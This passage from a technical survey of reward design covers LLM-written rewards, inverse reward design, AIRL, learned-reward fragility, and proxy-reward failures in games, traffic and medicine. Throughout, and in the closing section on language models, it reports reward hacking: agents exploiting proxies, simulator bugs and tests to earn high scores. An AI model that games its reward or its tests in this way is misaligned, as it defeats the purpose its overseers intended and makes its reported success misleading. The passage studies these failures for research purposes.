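The Eureka policy could not walk on the real robot, although the same method had worked well in simulation. Policies trained with DrEureka's reward function averaged 1.21 m/s without randomisation, so most of the improvement over Eureka came from the reward function. Adding GPT-4's randomisation ranges raised the average to 1.66 m/s.

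Both the test and GPT-4's choices contributed to the result. Without the limits, 15 of the 16 policies moved jerkily and dangerously, often triggering the motors' protective cut-off, and the researchers scored these trials as zero. Random ranges within the limits produced slower policies than GPT-4's ranges did. The full limits encouraged the robot to use too much force.

The comparison with human engineers is less clear. The best of the 16 configurations owes some of its lead to selection, because the researchers identified it from the robot trials. They could not reliably choose it in simulation, since each policy had trained under different physics. The average of the 16 is a fairer comparison, but the human-designed policy had trained to follow a range of speeds, not just 2 m/s.

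The method also worked on other tasks. A robot hand trained with DrEureka's best configuration turned a cube almost three times as far in 20 seconds as one trained with the human design. The average gain across all configurations was smaller, and the hand dropped the cube sooner. The Go1 also balanced on a yoga ball for an average of 15 seconds, with a person holding a loose strap for safety. The simulator treated the ball as rigid, while the real one was soft and bouncy. The researchers told GPT-4 about this difference before it chose the ranges.

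### Using video to check how the robot succeeds

A single score doesn't show whether a humanoid pushed a package to its destination or threw it there. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, found that reward functions from Eureka led a simulated humanoid to throw the package, although the instruction was to stand behind it and push. In their own system, RDA, a vision-language model divides the instruction into subtasks and uses videos of each trained policy to score its performance on each one. It then writes an explanation of what went wrong and revises the reward function.

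In one run, the humanoid leaned its body against the package instead of using its hands. RDA detected the weak hand contact and multiplied the reward for moving the package by a measure of contact with both hands, so this reward fell to zero if either hand lost contact. Over five rounds, the policy's alignment score, which measures how well its behaviour matches the instruction, rose from 0.30 to 0.68. The humanoid had been delivering the package since early in the search, so the success rate alone would have given no reason to continue searching.

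Across four humanoid tasks, RDA had an average alignment score of 0.70, compared with 0.47 for Eureka and 0.25 for human-written reward functions. Eureka's success rate was slightly higher than RDA's 42%, even though its policies often didn't carry out part of the instruction. The human-written reward functions had a success rate of 8%.

Lee and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge the videos during the search and GPT-4.1 to compute the final alignment scores. If these two related models miss the same faults, the scores will be too high.

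*ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with four-legged robots. A robot told to trot may pull itself along with its front legs and drag its hind legs, yet still earn a high reward for moving forward. The paper's system also revises reward functions using video, and keeps a record of earlier attempts so it can return to one that partly worked.

People preferred ROOT's policies in 51 to 63% of comparisons with other methods, a modest advantage. The results also show that a video rating and a physical measurement can disagree. When a simulated four-legged robot had to crawl sideways like a crab, a video model rated ROOT 4.44 out of 5 and an older system, Text2Reward, 2.72. But Text2Reward scored higher, 65% to 48%, on a measure based on when the feet touched the ground.

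### Comparing the methods under equal conditions

These systems are hard to compare because their designers used different tasks, language models and amounts of training. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (October 2026) addresses this with a benchmark called BIRD, which rebuilds 14 published methods from shared components. It compares six of them: Eureka, RF-Agent, RDA, REvolve, R* and CARD. The same language model wrote all the reward functions, and each search trained 40 policies, except CARD's, which trained four.

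The comparison covered 21 simulated tasks, of which ten used a robot arm, five used simple simulated bodies, four involved physical care of a person, and two required a humanoid to walk or crawl. REvolve did best on every group except the humanoid tasks, where RDA was ahead. REvolve keeps several separate populations of reward functions and combines promising ones, while Eureka continues from the single best one. None of the other methods consistently led.

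The researchers tested their 30 design choices by adding them to Eureka, RDA and CARD on nine tasks. The four that clearly helped were:

- judging each reward function by the version of its policy that earned the highest training reward, instead of the final version
- summarising the feedback before giving it to the language model
- ranking the candidates by task success
- showing the language model the last four turns of its work.

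The researchers had devised five of the 30 choices themselves, and only the first one on this list clearly helped.

They also built a new method by starting from RDA and trying 24 configurations on four robot-arm tasks. The final configuration, ERA-U, scored 0.21 higher than RDA on those tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1. Choosing among 24 configurations can overfit to the tasks used for testing, so results on other tasks matter more. A second version, ERA-S, is identical except that it ranks candidates by the benchmark's reward function instead of by video.

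ERA-S and ERA-U ranked first and second across all 21 tasks. Excluding the four tasks used to develop ERA-U did not change these positions, nor did excluding all seven tasks used at any stage of development. This is good evidence that a few simple choices carry over to new tasks, although all the tests used simulated robots and the same language model.

### High scores and human judgement

To check whether high scores meant good behaviour, two of the paper's authors watched 257 clips of trained policies without knowing which method had produced each clip. They rated whether each policy completed the task and whether it did so naturally.

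Their completion ratings agreed well with the benchmark score on the robot-arm tasks (rank correlation 0.78), but much less on the care tasks (0.36) and the humanoid tasks (0.26). Some of the disagreement on the care tasks arose because the videos often didn't show whether the robot's tool was touching the person.

On the walking and crawling tasks, 9 of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, the reward function supplied with the benchmark. The raters judged all nine unnatural, but they also gave the lowest possible naturalness rating in 70 of their 73 judgements on these tasks. Because the low-scoring policies looked just as unnatural, the nine cases don't show that pursuing a high score made the movement worse.

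Two policies the researchers scripted by hand are better evidence that the reference reward is faulty. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned about as much as the high-scoring learned policies. The walking reward depends on standing upright, moving forward at the right speed and using little effort, none of which requires ordinary steps.

In a more worrying example, a robot arm that had to scratch a simulated patient's itch scored well on the reference reward, but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with a force of over 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of a 300 kg object. A separate measure of patient preferences in the same benchmark gave this policy a low score, but a search that used only the reference reward would not have detected the problem.

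Across all the tasks they rated for naturalness, the raters considered 75 clips complete or nearly so, and found only 11 of these (15%) clearly unnatural. The exact share is uncertain because the correlation between the raters' naturalness ratings was only 0.54.

Video feedback from a vision-language model may also become less reliable as policies improve. On high-scoring policies, the model's completion ratings differed from the benchmark score by 0.42 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, almost double the difference on other policies. Even an accurate judge should sometimes disagree with a faulty benchmark, but the human ratings differed from the benchmark score by only about 0.23.

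### Searching for rewards without a language model

A search can also adjust the numbers in a fixed formula. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, used this approach to find intrinsic rewards, which encourage generally useful behaviour such as exploring. The agents had to find keys and open doors in small grid worlds. Metoyer publicly registered the search methods and the main tests in advance.

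The reward formula gives an agent four needs: to see something new, pick something up, drop something, and open or close a door or open a box. Each need, h, starts at 0.5. It can grow over time up to 1, and falls when the agent does the corresponding thing. The agent's overall drive is

V = sum over the four needs of w × h²,

where w is the weight of each need. At each step, the intrinsic reward is the amount by which V falls, and the agent receives this on top of the reward for completing the task.

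A search has to set 12 numbers: a weight for each need, how far the event reduces it, and how fast it grows back. Metoyer tried 120 random combinations and another 120 chosen by CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that concentrates on regions where earlier candidates did well. For each candidate, Metoyer trained three agents on each of two tasks and used their average success rate throughout training as the score.

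The three best candidates from CMA-ES scored between 0.68 and 0.71 during the search, but only 0.50 to 0.60 when Metoyer retrained agents on them with new random seeds. The optimizer's curse predicts such a drop, but the three best random candidates improved on retraining, so the new seeds may also have been easier for some rewards.

In the reward chosen from the CMA-ES candidates, picking up an object reduces the agent's need to pick things up from 0.5 to 0. With a weight of 0.632, this earns 0.632 × 0.5² = 0.158. The need never grows back, so picking up more objects earns nothing. The needs to drop objects and use doors don't grow back either, while the need for new views returns slowly. An agent can't earn more than 0.64 in intrinsic reward per episode, however often it repeats these actions.

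Metoyer compared this reward with four alternatives, training 20 new agents per task with each reward. The search did not use KeyCorridor. The table shows the average success rate over training.

| Reward | DoorKey | UnlockPickup | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.286 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Bonus for new situations | 0.603 | 0.006 | 0.064 |
| Best from random search | 0.867 | 0.294 | 0.298 |
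| Best from CMA-ES | 0.837 | 0.349 | 0.457 |
| Designed by hand | 0.903 | 0.073 | 0.768 |

Both searched rewards helped on the new task, but by the end only 4 of the 20 agents with the CMA-ES reward were solving it reliably, compared with all 20 agents with the hand-designed reward. The hand-designed reward had extra information on KeyCorridor, where it counted only picking up keys and opening the locked door. On UnlockPickup, where it counted any object and any door, it did much worse than the searched rewards.

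Metoyer suggests that the CMA-ES reward had adapted to tasks with one door. KeyCorridor has several doors, and an agent can use up its door reward on the first one, leaving none for opening the locked door later. Metoyer hasn't tested this explanation.

The last experiment added a shortcut to DoorKey, one of the tasks used in the search. An action that previously did nothing now set all four needs to zero, so an agent could collect the full 0.64 on its first move. Metoyer trained new agents with the CMA-ES reward, with and without the shortcut. The shortcut reduced the average success rate from 0.829 to 0.136, below the 0.286 that agents achieved with no intrinsic reward.

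Agents earned only slightly more intrinsic reward with the shortcut, averaging 0.637 per episode compared with 0.592 without it. The likely problem is that they no longer had to pick up keys or open doors to earn this reward, so it stopped guiding them towards the solution. Late in training, they used the shortcut in 7.9% of steps, less often than if they had chosen every action at random, so they had not become fixated on it.

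The search couldn't have selected against this failure, because the shortcut didn't exist in the environments where it tested candidates. Metoyer recommends adding foreseeable exploits to those environments and using tasks with different structures. This would help with an exploit that someone foresaw, such as a reset button, but not with one that nobody anticipated.

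## Reward functions inferred from designers and demonstrations

Designers can't penalise a hazard they haven't thought of. A robot can still allow for such gaps if it treats the written reward function as evidence of what the designer wants, not as a full definition. A program can also infer a reward function from an expert's behaviour instead of using a written one. In both cases, the evidence comes from particular environments and may not show what the designer or expert would want in others.

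### A reward function written without lava in mind

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, whose robot has to reach a target. She expects dirt paths and grass lawns, so she writes a reward function that favours reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. The robot later comes to a patch of lava, which Alice never thought of. Her reward function has no penalty for lava, so the highest-scoring route may go straight through it.

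In their model, each route ξ has a list of features φ(ξ), such as the number of squares of dirt, grass and lava that it crosses. The reward is the weighted sum w · φ(ξ). Alice writes the weights w̃, while w\* would express what she really wants. No route on her training maps crosses lava, so a lava weight of −10, 0 or +10 would produce the same behaviour there.

Inverse reward design is the problem of inferring w\* from w̃ and the training map, M̃. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward function if it leads to behaviour on the training map that the designer truly values:

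P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β × E[w\* · φ(ξ)])

The expectation covers the routes that the robot takes on the training map when it plans with w̃. The number β describes how good the designer is at this job, with 0 for someone who writes reward functions at random. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward:

P(w\* | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) × P(w\*)

Suppose the training map has a short route over grass and a longer one over dirt, and Alice can write one of two reward functions, one that sends the robot over the grass and one that sends it over the dirt. She writes the dirt-route function. If she cares about the grass, the dirt route is worth 2 points more to her. If she doesn't, the grass route is worth 1 point more because it is shorter. With β = 1, she would write the dirt-route function with probability e²/(e² + 1) = 0.88 in the first case and 1/(1 + e) = 0.27 in the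 second. If the two cases were equally likely beforehand, her choice raises the probability that she cares about the grass from 50% to 77%. With β = 3, it raises it to 95%.

The same calculation leaves the probabilities for the lava weight unchanged, because every lava weight makes Alice equally likely to write what she wrote. The robot's program correctly ends up with a fairly confident estimate of the grass weight and complete uncertainty about the lava weight.

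The full calculation takes a lot of computing time because it involves planning a route for every reward function Alice might have written. In one of their approximations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pretend that Alice demonstrated the dirt route β times and infer the reward from those demonstrations.

### Planning for the worst plausible reward

A robot can know which parts of its reward function are uncertain and still take risks. Suppose the shortest route crosses two squares of lava, a detour reduces the reward by 6 points, and lava weights of −10, 0 and +10 are equally likely. The average lava weight is 0, so a robot that maximises its average reward drives through the lava.

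Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sample plausible sets of weights and choose the route with the best worst case. The robot could lose 20 points on the lava route and would lose 6 on the detour, so it takes the detour. In their tests, finding the worst case separately at each step worked better than finding it for the whole route. The penalties for lava and grass can then come from different sampled sets of weights.

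This kind of planning needs a reference point because uncertainty about a constant added to every reward can change which route has the best worst case, even though the constant doesn't change which has the best average. The reference point that worked best was the robot's average behaviour on the training map. With it, when the reward is uncertain, the robot favours behaving as it did on that map.

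The researchers tested the method in Lavaland, a simulated grid, with a simulated designer. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. When the robot's features included a lava indicator, the cautious planner reliably avoided lava, although the written reward contained no information about that indicator. In a second test, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training, but on lava one gave the reading for the target and the other gave the reading for grass. The cautious planner went to a target on which both sensors agreed.

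The harder tests had no lava indicator, only 50 raw measurements for each square. The method still worked when the simulated designer fitted the reward directly to these measurements. It did worse when the designer based the reward on a classifier that labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. This inference was harder because the program had to find rewards for the raw measurements that would explain behaviour planned from the labels, and also work out how uncertain those rewards were.

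The planner avoids everything unfamiliar, including good things such as a giant pot of gold, an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. The method also fails if none of the reward functions it considers comes close to what the designer wants. The researchers suggest using the uncertainty about the reward function to decide what to ask the designer next.

### Asking designers about more environments

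Designers usually want one reward function that works in all their training environments, but a change that fixes the robot's behaviour in one can spoil it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let people write a separate reward function for each environment. Their program treats each one as evidence about the same true reward and multiplies the likelihoods. If one map has grass but no sand and another has sand but no grass, the two reward functions together provide evidence about both terrains.

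Ratner and colleagues asked people to design rewards for a grid world and for a robot arm with seven joints. Writing a separate reward function for each environment took 51.4% less time on average than writing a single one for all of them, and people rated it much easier. It also reduced regret in new environments by 69.8%. Regret is the true reward that a robot loses by planning with the inferred reward instead of the true one.

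When the researchers varied the difficulty and number of environments, the savings were smaller, at 25.7% of the time and 43.6% of the regret. The advantage was greatest when each environment contained only some of the relevant features. In the grid-world study, participants saw the correct route and had to find a reward function that reproduced it. The study therefore measured how well people turn known behaviour into reward values, which is only part of a designer's job.

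Separate rewards do not help if the environments leave out the revealing case, so He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, use a program to search for it. The program keeps a set of plausible true rewards, based on everything the designer has written so far. For each candidate environment, it estimates how much the designer's next answer would narrow this set, then proposes the environment with the largest expected reduction. Asking about a particular road is uninformative if all the plausible rewards lead to the same driving there.

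He and Dragan tested this on a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane. With simulated designers, their method found good rewards faster than choosing roads at random or choosing the most crowded ones. In one revealing case, two other vehicles on an almost empty road were enough to make the car crash. They also ran the method with 14 robotics experts from their own institution. The resulting rewards caused fewer violations, such as collisions and driving off the road, than those from the two simpler methods.

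Some of the driving that the experts rated worst broke none of the researchers' rules. In several cases, the car narrowly missed another vehicle, so a search for collisions would not have found them. But the program can propose only situations that its simulator can generate, so if the simulator has no ice, the designer will never get a question about an icy road.

### What a demonstration leaves open

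In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes an expert and infers a reward function that explains the expert's behaviour. It can then use this reward to train a policy in places where copying the expert's actions would fail. Inferring the reward is difficult because many reward functions explain the same behaviour.

Suppose a robot moves between a kitchen and an office by pressing one of two buttons. From either room, the red button leads to the office and the blue one to the kitchen. The expert receives a reward of 1 for every step that begins in the office, and so always presses red. An observer could equally well infer that the reward is for pressing the red button.

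These two explanations differ only by potential-based shaping, the kind of added reward that leaves the best policy unchanged. With γ = 0.9, a potential of 1 for the office and a potential of 0 for the kitchen, the shaped reward is r + 0.9Φ(s′) − Φ(s):

| Room | Button | Next room | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | Red | Office | 0 | 0 + 0.9 − 0 = 0.9 |
| Kitchen | Blue | Kitchen | 0 | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 |
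| Office | Red | Office | 1 | 1 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.9 |
| Office | Blue | Kitchen | 1 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |

The shaped reward is 0.9 for pressing red and 0 for pressing blue in every room. Suppose an electrician swaps the wires. A robot that starts in the kitchen and trains on the true reward learns to press blue and earns a return of 9. A robot that trains on the shaped reward keeps pressing red, never leaves the kitchen, and earns a true return of 0.

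The 0.9 reward for pressing red was correct shaping only while red led to the office. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) point out more generally that a reward inferred from behaviour in one environment may depend on that environment's dynamics (what each action does) and can mislead a policy when those dynamics change.

### A reward that depends only on the state

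Fu and colleagues propose learning a reward that depends on the current state and not on the action. In the example, such a reward can favour a room but not a button, so the expert's behaviour implies that the office is worth more than the kitchen. This is still true after the electrician's visit.

Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning or AIRL, trains a policy and a second network, the discriminator, against each other:

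1. The policy acts in the environment, and the program records its steps.
2. The discriminator learns to tell the policy's steps from the expert's.
3. The policy trains on a reward that is higher for steps that look like the expert's.
4. The cycle repeats until the discriminator can no longer tell them apart.

The discriminator's estimate of the probability that a step came from the expert has a fixed form:

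D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s)), where f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here g is the reward to be learned, and h acts as a potential that absorbs any shaping. The policy trains on log D − log(1 − D), which equals f − log π(a | s). After training, the program keeps g for use in new environments and discards h. Without this split, f would measure how good each action is compared with the best one in the training environment, which depends on that environment's dynamics.

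Fu and colleagues prove that the learned reward term g equals the true reward plus a constant if the environment is deterministic, the true reward depends only on the state, and all states are linked. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. The theory also assumes that the expert chooses better actions more often, with a particular amount of randomness. They also prove that if the true reward depends only on the state, any reward that gives the right policy under all possible dynamics must do so too.

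The linking condition isn't enough when chance determines the agent's next state. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three states. The middle state leads with equal probability to itself or to either of the other two, which are dead ends. All three states are linked, but if the expert can't influence which dead end comes next, its behaviour doesn't reveal which it prefers.

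Zhang and colleagues propose another condition, which amounts to requiring that the expert can't get trapped in two or more separate parts of the environment. This isn't enough either. If a conveyor belt carries the expert robot round a loop of three rooms whatever it does, the robot never gets trapped in one part of the loop, so the new condition holds. But the robot has no choices to make, so it reveals nothing about which rooms it prefers. The original linking condition correctly excludes this case.

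In practice, AIRL rewards still worked after some large changes. In one test, Fu and colleagues moved a wall in a small maze to block the demonstrated path. Only the state-only version of AIRL produced policies that consistently reached the goal. In another, they learned a reward from a simulated four-legged ant that ran forwards, then shrank and disabled its two front legs. A policy trained on the learned reward turned the ant to face forwards and crawled with the hind legs. It scored 130.3, compared with 315.5 for a policy trained on the true reward and −58.8 for one that imitated the original ant.

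Policies can score lower when the learned reward ignores actions but the true reward depends on them. In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the true reward includes a penalty for effort. With no change in the environment, policies trained with state-only AIRL scored 891.9, compared with 1839.8 when the learned reward could depend on actions. The missing effort penalty may explain part of this difference.

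The algorithm that trains the policy also affects whether the reward transfers. Zhang and colleagues studied soft actor-critic (SAC), which gives the policy a bonus for keeping its actions varied. They prove that if the expert was maximising the ordinary return, without this bonus, the learned reward has to compensate for the bonus. This correction depends on the expert's policy, and therefore on the old dynamics. They recommend learning the reward with PPO, which in their analysis does not add the bonus, and then training the new policy with SAC. In five transfer tests with mazes and simulated ants, this combination performed nearly as well as training on the true reward, while rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly.

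AIRL can also be hard to train. Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, gave it one demonstration of each of five simulated movement tasks, and it never reached a fifth of the expert's score. Their own method, PIRO, limits how far each update can change the reward. It beat the expert on four of the tasks and came close on the fifth. Fu and colleagues had used 50 demonstrations per task, which may be one reason AIRL did much better in their experiments. PIRO's transfer test was much less thorough than its imitation tests. Chen and colleagues added wind to a simulated Moon lander and report that the learned reward generally still worked, with some failures.

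### Rewards that fail to train a second policy

A learned reward can be wrong even when it is learned from true rewards. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a network fitted to the true rewards for the steps an expert took in a small grid world. The network matched the true reward closely on those steps, but in a changed version of the grid it would have led an agent to an object that destroyed the goal, giving a true return of zero.

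Some learned rewards fail even when the environment doesn't change. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) studies rewards learned from comparisons instead of demonstrations. A policy called the sampler produces short clips of behaviour. A labeller chooses the better clip in each pair, and a network learns a reward that predicts these choices. The sampler then trains on this reward and produces new clips.

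To measure mistakes, the researchers used a program as the labeller. If two clips have total true rewards R₁ and R₂, the program picks the first with probability exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)). It therefore picks a clip worth 3 over a clip worth 2 about 73% of the time. After the loop ended, the researchers froze the learned reward and used it to train a new policy, the relearner, from scratch.

An experiment in HalfCheetah varied the sampler's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps by changing how long it trained between rounds of comparisons, while keeping the number of comparisons at 2,000. With more training, the samplers performed better but the relearners performed worse. Ranking the learned rewards by the samplers' performance would therefore have put them in the wrong order.

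The explanation McKinney and colleagues suggest is that longer training makes the sampler produce mostly good clips, so the network gets few examples of clumsy running or the stages between clumsy and good. The sampler no longer needs guidance on these stages, but a relearner has to start there.

In a second experiment, the failures had a clearer cause. A wall with a narrow doorway divided a 20-by-20 grid into an inside room and an outside one, and the true reward favoured staying inside. The samplers stayed inside, so the comparisons contained little information about the outside, where the network sometimes mistakenly predicted very high rewards. Many relearners did better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero.

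Averaging the rewards of five networks fixed this, and every relearner then did at least as well as its sampler. If five networks make independent errors with a standard deviation of 10, their average has an error with a standard deviation of about 4.5, so a false reward outside is less likely to exceed the real reward inside. Averaging hardly changed the samplers' performance, so testing only the samplers would not have revealed the problem or shown that averaging fixed it.

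These were simple tasks with artificial labels. Borja Ibarz and colleagues had already seen similar failures in Atari games in 2018, but McKinney and colleagues caution that those failures may have a different cause.

### Measuring the distance between reward functions

Testing a learned reward function by training a new policy on it is slow and covers only one learner in one environment. If the true reward function is known, researchers can instead compare the two functions directly. They can't simply compare reward values, because shaping and rescaling can change every value without changing the best policy.

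In 2021, Adam Gleave and colleagues introduced EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison), a measure that removes these harmless differences. It first converts both reward functions to a standard form in which any potential-based shaping cancels. It then calculates the correlation, ρ, between the two standardised rewards over a chosen set of transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and a next state. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones.

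The two-button robot example shows how much depends on the choice of transitions. If the standardisation gives both rooms and both buttons equal weight, the true reward becomes +0.45 when the next room is the office and −0.45 when it is the kitchen. The "press red" reward becomes +0.45 for red and −0.45 for blue.

| Transitions compared | Correlation | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|
| Those possible with the original wiring | 1 | 0 |
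| Every combination of room, button and next room | 0 | 0.71 |
| Those possible with the swapped wiring | −1 | 1 |

An engineer who compares the two rewards only on transitions from the training environment would conclude that they are equivalent, although one of them leaves the robot stuck in the kitchen after the swap. Comparing them on every combination of state, action and next state reveals the difference. But in a realistic environment, most combinations are physically impossible, such as a robot crossing a building in one step. A learned reward has arbitrary values for these, which can make a useful reward look bad.

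Blake Wulfe and colleagues addressed this in 2022 with DARD, the dynamics-aware reward distance. It standardises the rewards with a model of the environment's dynamics, so it can focus on transitions that could happen, but its result applies only to those dynamics. For the two-button robot, the distance is 0 with the original wiring and 1 with the swapped wiring, so an engineer would have to know about the swap to find the problem.

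Like the trajectory alignment coefficient, both distances ignore shaping, so neither measures how easy a reward is to learn from. A larger distance doesn't always mean worse policies. In a 10-by-10 grid, McKinney and colleagues found that the learned reward's EPIC distance from the true reward began to grow once the sampler had trained for more than 400,000 steps, but the relearners' performance didn't noticeably suffer.

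### Choosing where to observe the expert

If the expert presses red with the original wiring and blue with the swapped wiring, an observer can rule out a preference for red. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) cite earlier proofs that demonstrations under two sufficiently different sets of dynamics can resolve the ambiguity about the reward. They ask which environments to choose when many are available and each demonstration is expensive.

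One method infers a reward from an expert's demonstrations in several environments, assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. In any one environment, some changes to the weights would alter the expert's behaviour and others would not, so demonstrations there provide information about only some aspects of the reward. After a warm-up in which it observes the expert in each environment in turn, the program repeatedly picks the most informative environment, the one where the expert's behaviour depends most on aspects of the reward that are still uncertain.

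Villin and colleagues prove a bound on how far a policy trained on the inferred reward can fall short of the expert in the worst of the available environments. After the warm-up, the bound shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the total number of demonstrations. It grows with the number of separate aspects of the reward that the environments can reveal. The number of environments affects only the length of the warm-up. The result holds with high probability if the warm-up uses no more than half the demonstrations and the program doesn't request too many at once from the same environment.

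A second theorem covers environments outside the available set. If behaviour there depends on aspects of the reward that none of the available environments reveal, the bound has an extra term that further demonstrations can't reduce. Similarly, no number of demonstrations on lava-free maps would show Alice's robot how she feels about lava.

The researchers tested the method on sets of ten small random environments, each with 20 states and 5 actions. When the dynamics in a set were equivalent, all methods did about equally well, including those that copied the expert's actions. As the dynamics became less similar, methods that observed the expert in only one environment fell further behind. When the environments all differed from each other about equally, the program chose them almost equally often, so it gained little over taking them in turn. The program helped most when some environments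 were much more distinctive than others.

The table shows how much reward the resulting policies lost in the worst of 1,000 new environments, multiplied by 100, after 100 demonstrations.

| Method | Evenly diverse set | Unevenly diverse set |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice without a warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
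| One environment, inferring a reward | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| One environment, copying the actions | 15.05 | 20.01 |

In experiments by Villin and colleagues, inferring a reward from demonstrations in a single environment worked worse than copying the expert's actions. Inverse reinforcement learning is supposed to help because a reward transfers better than a policy, but this advantage appeared only when the demonstrations covered several dynamics. The version without a warm-up got the best results, although their theorems don't cover it. They conclude that their warm-up is longer than necessary.

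In a further test with 100 random mazes, active choice without a warm-up did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. It often chose unsolvable mazes. When walls block every goal, the simulated expert wanders at random, which shows that all the squares it can reach are worth the same. A human expert might stand still or give up, and the program could draw the wrong conclusion.

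All the experts in these tests were simulated, and the program was given the amount of randomness to expect in their behavior. The method also makes sense only if changing the environment is easier than collecting another demonstration. That is a reasonable assumption for a driving simulator, where an engineer can make the road icy by changing a number, but not for a real road.

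## Proxy rewards in games, traffic control and medicine

A video game's score provides a ready-made reward function. In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent on the score of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race. Most people think the goal is to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course and none directly for progress.

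OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a boat-racing agent that learned to circle in a lagoon instead of finishing the race, timing its laps to hit three targets just as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored 20% more on average than human players. DeepMind (2020) treats the reward for hitting targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy, the same mistake that made the simulated cyclist ride in circles.

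### Traffic, epidemics and insulin

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) systematically studied when agents trained on a proxy reward fail at the true objective. They used four simulators, covering highway traffic, an epidemic, insulin dosing for diabetes and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine proxy rewards and paired each with a true objective that they could also compute. They then trained agents on the proxy and scored them on the true objective.

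In one traffic task, cars from an on-ramp have to merge onto a highway. Most cars follow a standard model of human driving, and the policy controls the acceleration of a few autonomous ones. The true objective is a short average commute with little acceleration. The proxy replaces commute time with the average speed of all the cars, which seems nearly equivalent.

Suppose 20 cars on a highway drive at 25 metres per second, but slow to 22 if a car merges from the ramp. If the car merges, all 21 cars average 22 metres per second. If it stops on the ramp, the average is 20 × 25 / 21, or about 23.8. The proxy reward, average speed, is therefore higher when the car stops, even though its passengers never arrive.

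Small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly, while larger ones learned to stop on the ramp. The change was abrupt, so someone who had tested only the smaller networks would have had little warning. For five of the nine proxies, the true score fell as the networks grew, and in four of those cases it fell abruptly.

Pan and colleagues also increased the agents' abilities in other ways:

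| What increased | Simulator | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network size | Highway merge | Rose | Fell abruptly |
| Training time | Riverraid | Rose | Rose at first, then fell |
| Precision of acceleration | Traffic | Roughly constant | Fell |
| Testing for infection | Epidemic | No clear change | Tended to fall slightly |

The traffic case is the most convincing because nobody wants a car stuck on a ramp. The other true objectives are more debatable. In the epidemic simulator, the proxy covers public health and the economy but omits the political cost of restrictions. The larger network imposed restrictions earlier, before intensive-care wards filled up, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Someone who cares less about political cost could consider this a success.

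For insulin, the proxy is the patient's health risk and the true objective is the expected cost to a patient with little money. The larger network reduced the risk but used more insulin, and its treatment cost more overall. Pan and colleagues price an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so preventing one visit saves money only if it takes fewer than about 4,200 extra units. A later study of the same simulator instead treats health as the true objective and uses a proxy that favours saving money on insulin, so whether an agent has hacked its reward depends on which objective is taken as the true one.

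In Riverraid, the fault was in the simulator rather than the proxy, which makes it a case of model exploitation. The proxy rewarded agents for keeping a plane alive without shooting, and it worked, since larger networks flew better and also earned more points in the game. But some agents exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while time kept running.

Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies without using the true score, by comparing each policy's action probabilities with those of a smaller, trusted policy. They tested three detectors on five tasks and measured how often each detector gave a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen bad policy than to a good one. Guessing would achieve 50%. Each detector did well on some tasks but scored below 60% on at least one. These figures are rough because there were only 10 to 23 policies per task.

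### When more capable agents hack more

Recent results are mixed on whether more capable language models hack rewards more. In one training environment, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports hacking rates of 48% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 65% for a 14-billion-parameter one. On programming tasks, *SpecBench* (2026) reports that stronger models hacked less, though none avoided it completely. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) associates reinforcement learning with substantially more hacking on identical tasks, which suggests that the kind of training matters as well as the model's ability.

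These results needn't conflict, because greater ability helps an agent both to find exploits and to do the task properly. In the traffic task, stopping on the ramp earns more proxy reward than the best possible merge, so a better optimiser will eventually learn to stop there. In coding tasks, a correct program can pass every test and earn the full reward, so a stronger model may have less use for an exploit than a weaker one that can't write a correct program.

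### Correlated proxies

Pan and colleagues found reward hacking even where the proxy and the true objective were strongly and positively correlated, so checking that the two usually agree does not rule out hacking. The correlation was negative only in the merging task with average speed as its proxy.

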